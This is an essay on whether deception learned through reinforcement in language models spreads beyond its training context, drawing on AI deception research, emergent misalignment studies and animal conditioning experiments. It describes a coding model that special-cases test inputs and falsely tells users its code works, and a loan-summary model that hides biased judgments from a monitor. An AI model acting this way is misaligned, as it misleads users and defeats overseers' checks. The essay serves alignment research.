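# Whether deception trained by reward stays confined to its training context in language models

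## The question and what would answer it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers shape those probabilities partly by reward. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Some attempts score well because they fool the scorer, and training reinforces those too.

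Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it only when its code passes every automatic test. On a hard problem, the model can't find a working solution. Instead, it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs for only those inputs, then tells the user that the function works. The code passes the tests and the model receives the full reward, which makes it slightly more likely to do the same thing next time. After thousands of rounds, it does this routinely.

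A model rewarded for deception on programming tasks with weak tests might mislead people only on tasks of that kind. It might also do so when it summarises a document that failed to open, or reports to an employer on how it spent a budget. Before receiving any reward, the network has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, a good deal of it about lying. Its deception may therefore spread more widely than popular accounts of animal conditioning would suggest, in which an animal repeats a rewarded response only in situations like the original one.

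### How reward enters training

That earlier learning is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next fragment of text across a vast collection of books, web pages and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to improve the predictions. Predicting the next line of a crime novel requires some understanding of what a liar would say. By the end of pretraining, the network can write lines for a dishonest character as readily as for an honest one.

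In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the pretrained model example answers, which it learns to imitate. This turns a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions politely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RL can therefore strengthen behaviour that nobody demonstrated or foresaw, as long as the model occasionally produces it.

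Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Faking a passing test result is a standard case. But a model can hack the reward without deceiving anyone. For example, it might special-case the test inputs and tell the user, "This only handles the tests, I could not solve the general problem."

### What counts as deception

Functional deception is behaviour that selection or reinforcement maintains because it produces false beliefs in others, whether or not the agent intends that. For example, females of the firefly genus *Photuris* answer the courtship flashes of *Photinus* males by imitating a receptive *Photinus* female, then eat the males that approach. A *Photuris* female needs no idea of what the male believes, but the flashing persists in her kind only because it misleads such males. Reward can give behaviour the same kind of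 function within one lifetime. The definition excludes honest mistakes. A father who mistakenly tells his son that the keys are on the desk has misled him, but misleading people is not the function of sincere reports.

The faked pass only partly fits this definition. The reward depended on the tests, and a test script has no beliefs to mislead. The model also told the user that the code works, but that claim did not affect the reward. The example would fit exactly if a human reviewer or another model had read the claim and rewarded the model because of it. There is no reason to assume that rewarding a model for cheating a scoring program generalizes in the same way as rewarding it for misleading a reader.

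Several writers on AI take a functional approach to deception, mainly to avoid arguing about whether networks have intentions. Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, hold that the relevant question for managing risk is whether people would call the behaviour deceptive if a human did it. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, count a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief from it that differs from the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition doesn't require the model to have intentions, but applying it still requires a claim about what the model believes.

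Intentional deception also requires the agent to choose the behaviour because it represents that another will come to believe something false. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, turn this philosophical idea into conditions that an observer could check against behaviour. They call their definition "functional", meaning behavioural, but it still requires intention. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intends to bring about the other's decision, the other believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the deceiver does not believe it. In their sense, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would act differently on learning it was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen otherwise had the effect already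 been in place.

Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack and 1 for taking the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, because retreating leads to an attack. If the opponent were certain never to attack, retreating would earn 3, so the weak signaller defends in order to influence the opponent, who goes on believing that it is strong. A submarine that sends an honest message garbled by noise does not meet the definition, and neither does a tennis umpire who calls a ball in because he thinks it was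 in.

The "would have chosen otherwise" test can be read in two ways when applied to a trained network, and the two readings can give different answers. The first is whether training would have produced a different model if fooling the reviewer had brought no reward, which is true of any reinforced trick. The second, which distinguishes a plan from a reflex, is whether the finished model would act differently in the middle of a task if it found out that the reviewer already knew the truth. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

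Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call the reflex conditioned deception. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The owner has a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. One test is to watch what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that points to conditioning.

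Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that another team trained by RL to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The data rewarded favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, and this got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its bias deliberately, or it may only have learned a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training task was so narrow, but they do not consider the question settled. Zoologists face a similar difficulty. *Detecting Animal Deception* (Courtland, 2015) explains how hard it is to establish scientifically that an animal is deceiving in the higher-order sense, which requires ideas about another's mind.

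In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) holds that a system has the capacity for deception if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that meet this minimum differ along five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness (whether the system has explicit internal representations of what it is doing) and situational awareness. These distinctions are useful for studying whether deception spreads beyond its training context, because two models that mislead equally often in training could differ a great deal in explicitness, which could plausibly lead them to behave differently in new situations.

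Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that even minimal definitions like this one count simple errors as deception. He gives the example of a model whose training text included forum posts insisting that a seahorse emoji exists. When asked about it, the model confirms that the emoji exists and links to a post. If satisfying users counts as the model's goal, the user's false belief serves that goal, yet the model has only repeated what it represents as true. This matters for experiments because RL can make a model less accurate as well as less honest, and an experimenter who counts every false statement as deception will confuse the two.

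### Why the difference matters for risk, and where it stops helping

Thormann compares two imaginary systems. System A represents what its listener believes and aims to change it, while system B produces misleading statements without any such representation. System B has only a stock of reflexes that work when circumstances happen to suit them, just as the flashes Photuris fireflies use to lure prey are useless against a bird. But system A can tailor its story to what the listener knows and can check. An agent that wants a reviewer to believe the code works can switch from rigged tests to a doctored log or a reassuring email as needed. On this reasoning, a system that represents its aim can deceive in new situations where a fixed trick would fail.

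Whether deception is a reflex or serves an aim does not settle how far it spreads. Thormann himself describes a game-playing AI that tracks and exploits its opponents' beliefs, but only about moves in that one game, so its deception is intentional and narrow. Unintentional deception that spreads is more troubling for language models. A firefly's flash has its own dedicated equipment, whereas a language model writes a false report to the user with the same weights it uses for everything else, and pretraining has already linked such reports to one another and to the sort of person who makes them. Reward that strengthens one false report may therefore strengthen others linked to it, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. An experiment on what causes a behaviour does not automatically show how far it spreads, or vice versa.

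### Four things that can spread

"It generalised" can mean at least four different findings. For the coding model they would look like this:

- The trick itself. The model special-cases test inputs in a programming language that it never saw in training.
- Readiness to cheat. Set to win a game or fill in a checked spreadsheet, it looks for the flaw in the scoring, by means that have nothing to do with test inputs.
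- Dishonesty in general. It tells a user that it has read an attachment which in fact failed to load, though no score is at stake.
- Broad ill will. It gives dangerous advice or speaks of humans with contempt, whether or not anything it says is false.

Behaviour of the last two kinds is called emergent misalignment when it appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. A model can show some of the four kinds without the others. It can hunt for loopholes everywhere and describe each one frankly when asked, or be vicious but truthful. Much of the disagreement about whether trained deception stays in its context comes from studies that measure different items on this list. One team could find special-casing in every programming language while another, studying the same model, finds no increase in lies during ordinary conversation.

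### Where a misleading output comes from

Before attributing deceptive outputs to reward, an experimenter has to rule out other sources. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) starts with a machine that flips two coins. One coin determines whether it outputs "I will trade on insider information" or "I will not", and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and denies it. The transcript looks like deceit, but the machine did not choose the denial for its effect on anybody.

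Shkolnikov describes four ways of reading too much into such transcripts and tests each on two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One is treating a model's later report as a record of an earlier decision. The models were told to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they named options spread across all ten. The text before that question was identical in every run, so no particular choice could have existed. When the prompt did fix a secret choice, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability. The first result is a reason not to rely on a model's explanation of why it cheated.

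Another error is to assume that the model favoured every false answer it gave. Models usually pick words by weighted chance, so they can give an answer they ranked lower. In a task about an equipment log, roughly one in five sampled answers was false in cases where the sampling rule allowed the false answer. These included cases where the model ranked the true answer higher.

Even a real preference for a falsehood may have nothing to do with misleading anyone. To test this, Shkolnikov had the models play a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and was asked about it by its manager. In one version the manager already knew of the tip, and in the other she did not. When no money depended on the answer, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen if she did not know. That is decent evidence that the listener's ignorance itself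 affects the output. The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the questions were positively framed, but 8 and 1 when they were negatively framed.

The remaining error is about where the deception came from, and it bears most directly on reward. Shkolnikov gave the models a bare role, then added a motive to conceal, then added an explicit cover story. The cover story raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, which means much of the deception came from the prompt. Any concealment that remained under the bare role could still have come from pretraining, and the experiment could not show whether it did.

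Shkolnikov takes this as a reason to doubt that any existing experiment has found deception that belongs to the model itself. That standard looks too strict, since everything a network does comes from its training, its input and chance. To study whether deception spreads, it is enough to identify which part of the training produced the behaviour. His experiments cannot show what reward adds, because the models received no reward for deceiving. Comparing training with and without that reward can show this.

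### What a sound test needs

Experimenters can train two copies of one pretrained model on the same programming problems for the same number of steps. One copy gets tests that are easy to fool. For the control copy, they repair the tests so that special-casing earns no reward. Long RL of any kind can change a model's manner, its accuracy and the effects of its earlier safety training, so only the difference between the two copies can be attributed to rewarding deception.

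Both copies then face new tasks at increasing distance from the training. Near transfer means the behaviour appears in new but similar tasks, such as programming problems in another language. Far transfer means it appears where the form, subject and payoff all differ, as when the model reports to a patient on a medical record it could not open. A behaviour is context-bound if it appears only in situations that share features with the training. A medical question that is laid out like a code file or mentions a grader may trigger the behaviour through that cue alone, so the experimenters need versions of each test with and without such cues.

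A simple number helps to compare results. Say, to invent a case, that a trick rises from 5% of answers to 90% in the training setting, and from 5% to 20% in a new one. The rise in the new setting divided by the rise in training is the transfer ratio:

(20 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 15 / 85 ≈ 0.18

About 18% of the rise carried over. If the control copy, which stayed at 5% in the training setting, also rose from 5% to 12% in the new setting, then seven of the fifteen points would not be due to the deceptive reward, and the ratio would fall to 8/85, or about 0.09.

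The 20% average could come from very different results. Four of five training runs might have stayed at 5% while the fifth went to 80%. The outcome of RL depends on which tricks the model happens to try early, so a single run could have suggested either no spread or severe spread. Alternatively, the rate might be 35% on prompts with a test file and 5% on prompts without one, in which case the trick has not spread beyond its training context.

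The ratio can only be used when the same behaviour can be measured in both settings. Special-casing test inputs has no counterpart in a conversation about tax, so for general dishonesty or ill will it is more sensible to report the plain difference from the control, on a measure suited to the new setting. A small ratio can still matter. If misleading answers in ordinary use go from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio against the same training rise is about 0.01, but a system that answers a million questions a day would give nine thousand more misleading answers daily.

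## How far conditioned behaviour spreads in animals

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish (1956) measured something close to a transfer ratio in pigeons. They trained four groups of hungry pigeons to peck at a small disc for grain, with the disc lit in a different pure colour for each group (530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres). They then stopped the food, showed every bird a series of colours in mixed order and counted the pecks at each. Without grain, the birds could not learn to peck at new colours during the test.

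A bird trained at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, pecked most at that colour, less at 540 and 560, and very little at colours 40 or more nanometres away. Psychologists call this curve a generalization gradient. Groups trained at other colours produced similar curves, each centred on its training colour. Pigeons can distinguish lights that differ by only a few nanometres, so a bird that pecked at 560 had probably not mistaken it for 550. Even this simple habit spread to colours the bird could tell were new, and it weakened gradually as they differed more from the training colour.

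### Shepard's law

Wavelength is a crude measure of distance. Violet and red lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet most people find violet more like red than like green. Roger Shepard (1987) therefore measured distance in a psychological space, a map in which stimuli that a learner treats alike lie close together. He drew such maps from data on pigeons and people, covering colours, shapes and speech sounds, and found that the response fell in much the same way each time:

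g(d) = exp(−k × d)

In the formula g = exp(−kd), d is the distance between the trained stimulus and a new one, g is the response to the new stimulus as a share of the response to the trained one, and k sets how quickly the response falls with distance. If k = 1, the learner responds at about 61% of the trained level at a distance of 0.5 and about 5% at a distance of 3. The same training can therefore transfer widely or hardly at all, depending on how far the new stimulus is from the trained one in the learner's representation.

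Shepard also explained the shape of the curve. An animal that eats a good berry learns that the berry belongs to some region of edible things, but not how large the region is or where in it the berry sits. Along a single dimension, a region of size s that contains the first berry also contains another at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. The animal has to average this probability over all the sizes it considers possible. If it gives size s the weight k² × s × exp(−k × s), the average probability is exactly exp(−k × d), and the average region size is 2/k. Other reasonable assumptions about size give similar curves.

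On this account, k depends on what the animal expected before the reward arrived. If an animal expects regions three times as large, its k is 1/3 instead of 1, and its response at distance 3 is 37% instead of 5%.

Shepard's law is testable, although it looks circular because he inferred the distances between stimuli from the same responses they are meant to explain. One curve and a map with few dimensions must fit every pair of stimuli at once, and the data could have failed to fit.

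### Narrow responses need contrast

H. M. Jenkins and R. H. Harrison (1960) showed how much a gradient depends on the training schedule. Their pigeons pecked a key for food while a tone of 1,000 hertz sounded. For some birds the tone never stopped during training. For others it alternated with silence, and pecking earned food only during the tone. All the birds then heard tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz.

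The birds that had always heard the tone pecked at much the same rate whatever the pitch, so their gradient was nearly flat. The birds that had also had periods of silence without reward pecked fastest at 1,000 hertz and progressively less at higher and lower tones. This second schedule, which gives reward when a cue is present but not when it is absent, is called discrimination training. In a follow-up, Jenkins and Harrison (1962) rewarded pecking at 1,000 hertz but not at 950, and the gradient became even steeper.

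Guttman and Kalish got steep gradients for colour without any discrimination training. A likely reason is that pigeons find food by sight and had already learned that colour matters, whereas pitch had never helped them find grain. If so, their narrow responding also came from contrast between rewarded and unrewarded cases, but before the experiment. Reward by itself did not teach the birds with flat gradients which features mattered. The popular picture of conditioning as narrow fits animals that have met both rewarded and unrewarded cases, but fits poorly where reward was constant.

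Training an animal to tell two stimuli apart can also shift its strongest response past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one. A pigeon that earns food at 550 nanometres and none at 560 will typically peck hardest at about 540, an effect called peak shift. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found peak shift in people too, but only early in testing. Later in the test, the peak gave way to a gradient that rose steadily in one direction. The early peak shift appeared in people who could not put the difference between the training stimuli into words. Livesey and McLaren conclude that people moved from generalizing by physical similarity to generalizing by a rule they could state. A learner that finds a rule such as "the brighter one is correct" can apply it just as well to a very bright stimulus as to one near the training example, so its response does not weaken with distance.

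*Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* describes a test that separates generalization by similarity from generalization by rule. Suppose a learner is trained to respond left to A and to B when each is shown alone, but right to the pair AB. It then learns to respond left to C and to D, and is shown the pair CD for the first time. It should respond left if it goes by the pair's similarity to C and D, but right if it has learned the rule that a pair gets the opposite response to its parts. Adult humans followed the rule, while rats and pigeons followed the similarity. A learner that can form rules may therefore generalize much further from its training than a pigeon would.

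### Suppressed responses return elsewhere

Trainers can also try to remove a response by no longer following it with food. The response then dwindles, a process called extinction. The psychologist Mark Bouton has argued from decades of experiments that extinction leaves the original learning in place. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review from his laboratory, describes extinction as inhibition specific to a particular context. If the context changes, the response can return, which researchers call renewal.

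In rat studies, a context is a set of background features that stay constant through a session. In one experiment described in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, the contexts differed in the size and spacing of the floor bars, the wall materials, the placement of levers and food cups, and the smell. *SSCC TD* tests a computer model of conditioning on the design of a classic renewal experiment by Bouton and Peck. Rats received 40 pairings of a tone with food in chamber A. They then heard the tone 28 times without food, some rats in chamber A and others in chamber B. When the rats from chamber B returned to chamber A, they responded to the tone again.

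Conditioned responding carries over to a new chamber more easily than extinction does. In Bouton's experiments, moving the animal from context A to context B straight after conditioning usually has little effect on the response. Bouton proposes that extinction gives the tone a second meaning that contradicts the first, and that the animal uses its surroundings to decide between them. Before extinction, the tone has only one meaning, so the animal does not need its surroundings to interpret it. In *Contextual Change After Fear Acquisition Affects Conditioned Responding and the Time Course*, however, a change of context between fear conditioning and extinction had a pronounced effect on responding even before extinction was complete.

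Renewal also depends on how the context changes. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* reports experiments with rats trained on alcohol or sucrose. The response came back reliably when the rats returned to the chamber where they had first learned it. In a third chamber, used for neither conditioning nor extinction, it came back only in a subset of the rats. When conditioning and extinction had taken place in the same chamber, moving the rats to a different one did not bring the response back. So the original cues matter more than novelty. According to *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect*, only 45–65% of human participants typically show renewal in tasks that involve no fear.

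### Two cases of deception shaped by reward

All of this concerns pecking and food-seeking. There are far fewer experiments on misleading others.

Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, taught two pigeons, Jack and Jill, to exchange information about a hidden colour. Jack pecked a key marked "What color?". Jill looked behind a curtain at a light that Jack couldn't see, then pecked the letter for its colour (red, green or yellow). Jack pecked "Thank you", which gave Jill grain, and then pecked the colour that matched her letter to earn his own grain. The training took about five weeks. After five days together, the pair was right more than 90% of the time.

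Lanza, Starr and Skinner (1982) taught the same kind of exchange to two pigeons and then gave more grain for reports of red than for reports of yellow or green. Both birds began reporting red when the hidden colour was something else. The paper's summary calls this a "period", which suggests that the misreporting didn't last, but gives no count of trials. The extra grain depended on which letter the bird pecked, so its partner's mistake seems to have been a side effect, much as the coding model's false claim to the user was a side effect of passing the tests. The misreporting involved the same keys and the same three colours as before, so it does not show whether a bird that learned to misreport red would misreport anything else.

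The chimpanzee experiment comes closer to functional deception, because the animal was sometimes rewarded only if someone else made a mistake. Woodruff and Premack (1979) let a chimpanzee watch food being placed in one of several containers out of its reach. A trainer who did not know where the food was then came in and searched whichever container the chimpanzee seemed to indicate by pointing, looking or turning its body. A cooperative trainer who found the food gave it to the chimpanzee. With a competitive trainer, the chimpanzee got food only if the trainer chose an empty container. The two trainers dressed differently so the chimpanzee could tell them apart.

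Later accounts disagree about the result. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, reports that after 120 trials all four chimpanzees reliably indicated the right container to the cooperative trainer and an empty one to the competitive trainer. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, write that only two of the four ever learned to stop giving the location away to the competitive trainer, and that this took dozens of trials. The learning was slow in both accounts, and Heyes argues that this is what one would expect from an animal gradually learning that pointing at the food brings nothing when the trainer wears a certain costume. Hare and colleagues add that such skills don't generalize easily to new settings. Neither account describes a test with a new rival or a new kind of contest.

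Anderson, Kuroshima and colleagues (2001) varied the setting in *Training squirrel monkeys (Saimiri sciureus) to deceive*. Three monkeys gradually learned, with the help of coloured containers, to reach towards the food for a cooperative trainer and away from it for a competitive one. When the experimenters put the food under the container that was normally empty, the deception disappeared. When they added more containers, the monkeys steered the competitive trainer to the empty one farthest from the food. The deception therefore depended on a particular arrangement but was somewhat flexible within it. The monkeys did not seem to take account of what the trainer knew.

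Learning during a transfer test can look like transfer, as Heyes shows with a 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues. Chimpanzees learned to take advice from a trainer who had hidden some food rather than one who had left the room. In the transfer test, both trainers stayed while a third person hid the food, but one of them had a paper bag over his head. Averaged over the 30 test trials, the chimpanzees chose about as accurately as at the end of training, as if they understood that seeing leads to knowing. But they performed at chance at the start of the test, and because correct choices still earned food, they could simply have learned to use the bag as a new cue.

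Chimpanzees trained on artificial signals often show this kind of narrowness. MacLean and Hare (2015) describe chimpanzees that learned to search where a person pointed when the finger was a few centimetres away, but no longer did so reliably when the person stood a metre back.

But chimpanzees behave differently when they compete for food without having to learn a signal. Hare and colleagues put eight of them, one at a time, opposite a person who pulled the food away whenever they reached for it openly. In three new set-ups, the chimpanzees preferred from their first trials to approach by a route the person couldn't see, sometimes moving away from the food first to get there. In some conditions the person removed the food whichever way the chimpanzee came, so those trials could not have taught it to hide. The chimpanzees had competed with one another for food all their lives, and they apparently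 applied what they knew about rivals and lines of sight at once, while the costume trick took many trials to learn. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a later review, still rates the experimental evidence for deception in chimpanzees as weak, but accepts that they seem to conceal food from rivals.

### What the comparison predicts for networks

If Shepard was right, the spread of a rewarded habit depends on distance in the learner's own representation, and an observer's opinion of which tasks look alike is a poor guide to that distance. Learning to treat two signals alike can bring them closer together in that representation. According to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, when pigeons have learned to choose the same answer for two quite different-looking signals, they often apply something new they learn about one signal to the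 other without further training.

Pretraining on human text may place a faked test result and a lie to a customer close together in a network's representation, even though one is code and the other a friendly email, because people write about forged results and lying salesmen in much the same terms. Suppose, for illustration, that the two are 3 units apart when measured by wording and 0.5 when measured by meaning, and that a habit weakens with distance d as e^(−kd). With k = 1, the habit of faking tests would carry over to customers at 5% of its trained strength if distance depends on wording, and at 61% if it depends on meaning. Pigeons don't learn from a comparable body of writing, so their narrow generalisation is weak evidence that a language model's would also be narrow.

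Contrast during training should matter for networks as it did for Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons. A model that is rewarded for false reports throughout training, and never meets a case in which only an honest report is rewarded, resembles the pigeons that heard the tone throughout theirs. Nothing in its training distinguishes situations where deception is rewarded from those where it isn't, so the natural prediction is a flat gradient, with deception about as likely in new contexts as in the training context. Mixing benign data with the bad data could supply the contrast, but it might narrow the habit without removing it, leaving a model that misleads people only when particular cues appear.

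Extinction results in rats suggest that later honesty training may not remove a model's deception in every context. Suppose a developer finds that a model fakes test results and trains it to be honest in ordinary chat conversations. If networks resemble rats here, the honesty would hold best in chat, and the faking would be most likely to return when the model next worked on code with an automatic grader. The rat results also suggest that an unfamiliar setting would trigger the faking less reliably than the original one, so an evaluator looking for leftover deception should test the model in conditions as close as possible to those where reward first produced it.

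These predictions rest on an analogy that may fail because networks differ from animals. A pigeon's brain changes a little with each grain of food, while RL adjusts a network's weights using thousands of attempts at once, and nobody has established that the same exponential curve describes the result. Still, the animal studies undermine the assumption that a rewarded behaviour stays confined to the conditions in which it was rewarded. In pigeons, it did so only when the birds had learned, in the laboratory or earlier, to tell those conditions from others.

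## Theoretical arguments for wide and for narrow transfer

The coding model earned reward for special-casing test inputs while telling users that its code worked. Training made that output more likely, but many different changes to the weights would have the same effect. Training might strengthen a general tendency to deceive, or change the kind of character the model portrays. It might instead add a behavior that only test files trigger, or a rule about test inputs that has nothing to do with deception. People who disagree about how far trained deception spreads largely disagree about which of these changes training tends to make.

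### Reusing a concept from pretraining

One argument for wide transfer starts from what the network already has:

1. Pretraining leaves a network with an internal representation of deceiving, which it uses for many kinds of text, from crime novels to court reports.
2. Training strengthens existing representations more easily than it builds new ones.
3. The representation of deceiving helps to produce the rewarded false reports.
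4. Reward therefore strengthens that representation, and the network deceives more in every task that draws on it.

On the second premise, Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. That person can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general, because they already have that concept. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare training with evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones to many uses rather than growing a new limb for each. They also report that tools built to pick out concepts inside a pretrained network usually still work after it has become an assistant. But they warn that reused representations may be the easiest ones for researchers to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

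None of the premises requires an intention to deceive. Shkolnikov describes a person who reads out a misleading script whenever a certain situation arises. The listener is deceived, although the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. Similarly, a representation of deceiving could make certain words more likely, such as a confident report of success after a failure, without the network working out what the user believes.

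The argument for wide transfer is weakest at the step from a shared concept to shared behaviour. A network also needs a concept of deception to summarise a fraud trial or warn a user about a fake bank email, so strengthening the concept might only make it better at spotting lies. For reward to spread lying, the concept has to help cause the false report, not just be active at the time. Even then, reward might strengthen only the link from test files to the concept, which would not change behaviour on other tasks.

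Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's chance of making a false report is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where the score s starts at −4 in every task, a chance of about 2%. To succeed at its coding tasks, the model needs a score of 1, or about 73%. Training can add the five points through a general tendency to deceive, which raises s in every task, or through a tendency that raises s only when a test file is present.

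If the general lean supplies all five points, the model also misleads patients and customers 73% of the time. If it supplies one point, the model misleads them about 5% of the time. The coding examples fit both cases equally well because they all contain a test file. In a case this simple, ordinary gradient training would raise both leans equally, and the model would mislead patients and customers about 18% of the time. If the developers also rewarded honest answers on tasks without test files, the general lean would shrink, much as Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons responded more selectively to a tone when their training included periods of silence without food.

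Models may also have more than one representation of deception for reward to strengthen. Smith and colleagues warn that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common internally, so a detector that caught every strategic lie could miss reflexive deception. If so, rewarding reflexive deception would not necessarily make a model more likely to plan a deception.

If concept reuse is the main mechanism, rewarding one kind of deception should increase other kinds, but should have much less effect on frank cruelty or openly reckless advice.

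### Treating answers as evidence about the speaker

The other argument for wide transfer is that training changes the character a model plays. According to Marks and colleagues, a pretrained network can imitate a vast range of people, fictional characters and machines, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, to answer users. They predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Since the same character answers every question, training on code can change what the model says about medicine or politics.

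The character account is the best-known explanation of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original finding that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. Presenting the same code as material for a security course removed most of the effect. On the character account, a programmer who inserts security holes into someone's code unasked is probably malicious, while one who writes them for a class is only doing what the teacher asked. The same reasoning would explain inoculation prompting, where a changed instruction gives the bad answer an innocent meaning.

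The account also predicts that some well-meant training teaches dishonesty. A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions confidential could train it to answer either "I don't know" or "I can't say" when a user asks about them. Both answers keep the instructions secret, but Marks and colleagues expect training on the first, which is untrue, to produce a character more willing to lie in general.

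Training a model to write persuasive lines for a liar in a play would help separate concept reuse from character inference. Concept reuse predicts at least some increase in real deception, because the task exercises the concept of deceiving. Character inference predicts little or none, because honest playwrights often write liars. Marks and colleagues make a similar point that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising a child for playing a bully on stage teaches the child to act. Rewarding a model for open cruelty would test the reverse case. Character inference predicts that the model would also lie more, because cruel people seem less trustworthy, whereas concept reuse gives no particular reason to expect this.

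Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on answers about health, careers and car maintenance, comparing answers from a model instructed to be evil with answers that were simply incorrect. The evil answers made the models broadly misaligned and left their general knowledge intact. The incorrect answers lowered their general knowledge and produced almost no misalignment. This fits character inference, but the evil answers also contained more openly harmful content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what the answers imply about the speaker. It also does not explain why wrong advice has produced broad misalignment in other studies.

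Nadaf compares the inference account with the possibility that broad transfer is merely a by-product of adjusting weights that serve several purposes. If training works like inference, the link between the narrow lesson and broad behaviour should exist before training starts. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects should also increase misalignment, because a speaker who gives bad advice about both medicine and money seems worse than one who gives bad advice only about medicine. Nadaf found both effects in one model with 14 billion parameters.

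Other results from the same model are less favourable. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on the same code in its classroom framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two shared. Ordinary chat data pushed the model more strongly than insecure code did. After 375 steps, a judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of the answers from the insecure-code models misaligned, against 4.5% to 8.0% for the classroom versions. Intent measurably changed the first update but did not produce the expected difference in behaviour.

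Some of the evidence for character inference has also weakened. Advocates pointed out that a handful of good examples could undo emergent misalignment, as one would expect if the network had merely switched roles. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained the quick recovery. When the lengths were evened out, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

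Changing what a model believes about reward hacking should also change what a hack implies about the speaker. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at the AI company Anthropic in which invented documents removed the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, and the wider misalignment vanished. But when *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used invented documents in a simple open RL task, misalignment still spread, even though tests suggested the model had absorbed the belief. An instruction permitting the hack did reduce the spread in the same task. A defender of character inference can reply that a belief learned from documents may not affect the model while it writes code. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

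### An inference worked through

Character inference does not always predict wide transfer, because the conclusion depends on which explanations the network has available. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are three hypotheses about whoever wrote a set of coding answers:

- The writer is honest but makes mistakes, and produces what looks like a hack with probability 0.01 per example.
- The writer follows a local rule of gaming tests, and hacks with probability 0.9.
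- The writer is deceptive in general, and hacks with probability 0.6, since even a habitual liar sometimes solves the problem properly.

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability, or prior, by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to 1. With priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, in the order above, the products after two hacks are 0.90 × 0.01² = 0.00009, 0.09 × 0.9² = 0.0729 and 0.01 × 0.6² = 0.0036. Dividing by their sum, 0.07659, gives the generally deceptive writer a probability of about 5% and the local rule nearly all the rest.

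Suppose instead that the local rule is a less familiar idea, so the priors are 0.985, 0.005 and 0.01. Two hacks now raise the probability of the deceptive writer to about 46%, although its prior is the same as before.

| Hacks seen | Deceptive writer, local rule familiar (prior 0.09) | Deceptive writer, local rule unfamiliar (prior 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 6% | 29% |
| 2 | 5% | 46% |
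| 10 | 0.2% | 3% |

How far deception spreads from the same two examples depends heavily on whether pretraining has made "someone who games tests but is otherwise honest" a familiar sort of person. If a deceptive writer would mislead a customer half the time and the others never would, the predicted rate of misleading customers after two hacks is about 2% when that sort of person is familiar and 23% when it isn't.

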